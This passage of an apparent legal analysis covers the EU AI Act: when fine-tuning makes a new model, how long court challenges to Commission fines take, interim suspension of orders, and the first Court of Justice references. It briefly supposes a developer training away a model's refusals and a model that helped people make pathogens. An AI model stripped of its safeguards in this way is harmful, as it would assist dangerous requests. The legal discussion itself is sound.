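The same reasoning could go against a company below the threshold. If Halden used 1% of the original compute to train away the model's refusals, a Court concerned with the purpose of the Act might well call the result a new model. The guidelines might still protect Halden against a fine for past conduct, but not in its dispute with the Spanish insurer.

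The stricter threshold for companies that cannot find out how much compute the original model took looks harder to defend. The Commission needs some figure to use when the real one is secret, but whether Halden's version counts as a new model does not depend on whether another company discloses its compute.

### How long a fined developer would wait

In recent years, cases in each of the two courts have taken about a year and a half on average, according to the Court's annual statistics. These averages include many simple disputes, such as those over trade marks, so the recent cases against technology companies are a better guide.

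Meta sued over its supervisory fee on 5 February 2024 and received a judgment 19 months later, in a dispute that concerned only the Commission's method. Two of Apple's cases under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition rules for the largest platforms, took at least 30 months. They carry 2023 case numbers, and the General Court decided them on 8 July 2026, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case-Law Digest July 2026* (2026). The appeal in the WhatsApp case took about three years, and it concerned only whether the company was allowed to sue.

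If the Commission fined Brenta on 1 June 2027, these figures would give the following timetable:

| Step | At average speed | At the speed of Apple's and WhatsApp's cases |
|---|---|---|
| Brenta sues | August 2027 | August 2027 |
| The General Court rules | February 2029 | February 2030 |
| The losing side appeals | April 2029 | April 2030 |
| The Court of Justice rules | October 2030 | April 2033 |

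Brenta should plan for a duration close to the one in the right-hand column, since its case would be among the first under a new law and would involve a large technical file. It could take even longer. The Commission fined Google in June 2017 for favouring its own shopping service, and the case ended in September 2024. The Court of Justice can also send a case back to the General Court, which prolongs the proceedings.

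A company can ask for a faster procedure. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, did so when it challenged its status under the Digital Markets Act, and it got a first judgment in about eight months. It lost and appealed in 2024, but the Court of Justice of the European Union (2026) scheduled the hearing for 12 May 2026, so the wait for the appeal cancelled out most of the time saved.

A question from a national court can be answered sooner. The Court of Justice answered the French question about the banking guidelines in 19 months. If the Spanish judge asked in 2027 what "provider" means, Halden and the insurer might have an answer while Brenta was still waiting for its first judgment. That answer would also guide the Commission and every other developer.

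### Complying in the meantime

Suing does not suspend a Commission decision. A fined company usually either pays provisionally or provides a bank guarantee. If it pays and then wins, the Commission has to return the money with interest. Brenta, with a turnover of €20 billion, could do either fairly easily for the €90 million fine in the earlier example.

Orders are more of a problem. If the Commission tells Brenta to withdraw a model in 2027, a judgment in 2030 that the model was lawful will help Brenta little, because hardly anyone will want the model by then. Brenta can ask the President of the General Court to suspend the order until the judgment. It has to show that its case is serious at first sight, and that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm in the meantime. Losing money is usually not enough, because the EU can compensate a company for that later. The President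 also weighs Brenta's interests against the public's.

The balance of interests can decide whether a court suspends a legal duty, as it did for Amazon in 2024. The Digital Services Act required Amazon to publish a searchable archive of the advertisements on its store, and Amazon argued that this would reveal confidential information to competitors. The President of the General Court suspended the duty in September 2023, and the Vice-President of the Court of Justice restored it in March 2024. He accepted that Amazon would probably suffer serious and irreparable harm, but gave more weight to the law's aims, which a suspension could delay for years.

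Brenta would probably fare no better if the Commission had evidence that its model helped people make pathogens. Its chances would improve if the order rested on missing paperwork, or on a contested interpretation of the Act with no sign of danger. While the order stands, Brenta has to obey it or risk a further fine.

### AI Act cases so far

As of December 2026, the Court of Justice does not appear to have interpreted any provision of the AI Act. All known references come from the Sofia District Court, and none of the published questions concerns Chapter V.

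The Court received the first questions about the Act on 25 November 2024. In *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), a telecoms company is suing a customer over unpaid bills. The customer argues that the company calculated the charges with an automated decision-making system covered by Article 86(1) of the Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025) reports that the Bulgarian judge sent 17 questions, some about consumer law.

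In July 2025 the same judge's court sent a second reference in the dispute between the same parties. *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026) records that the Court of Justice rejected it that December as manifestly inadmissible, because it did not adequately explain why the Bulgarian court needed an answer or how EU law related to the national rules. The order did not interpret any part of the AI Act. In May 2026, *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (Smith, 2026) still treated the first reference as undecided.

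The other case is between two insurers. A court-appointed expert wrote a report with the help of software that may contain AI, and the judge wants to know whether the court can rely on the report. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* listed ten questions and marked the case as pending in August 2026. Smith thinks neither this reference nor the first can yet succeed on Article 86, which did not apply when the Bulgarian court asked about it.

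Two of the ten questions could still matter to model developers. One is whether a national court may ask for an interpretation of provisions that are in force but do not yet apply. The other is whether the Act covers legal relationships that began before its provisions applied and continue afterwards. Providers of older models have until August 2027 to make them comply. If the Court accepts questions about provisions that do not yet apply, a customer's lawsuit over one of these models could lead to a ruling on the provider's duties before the Commission can enforce them against that provider.
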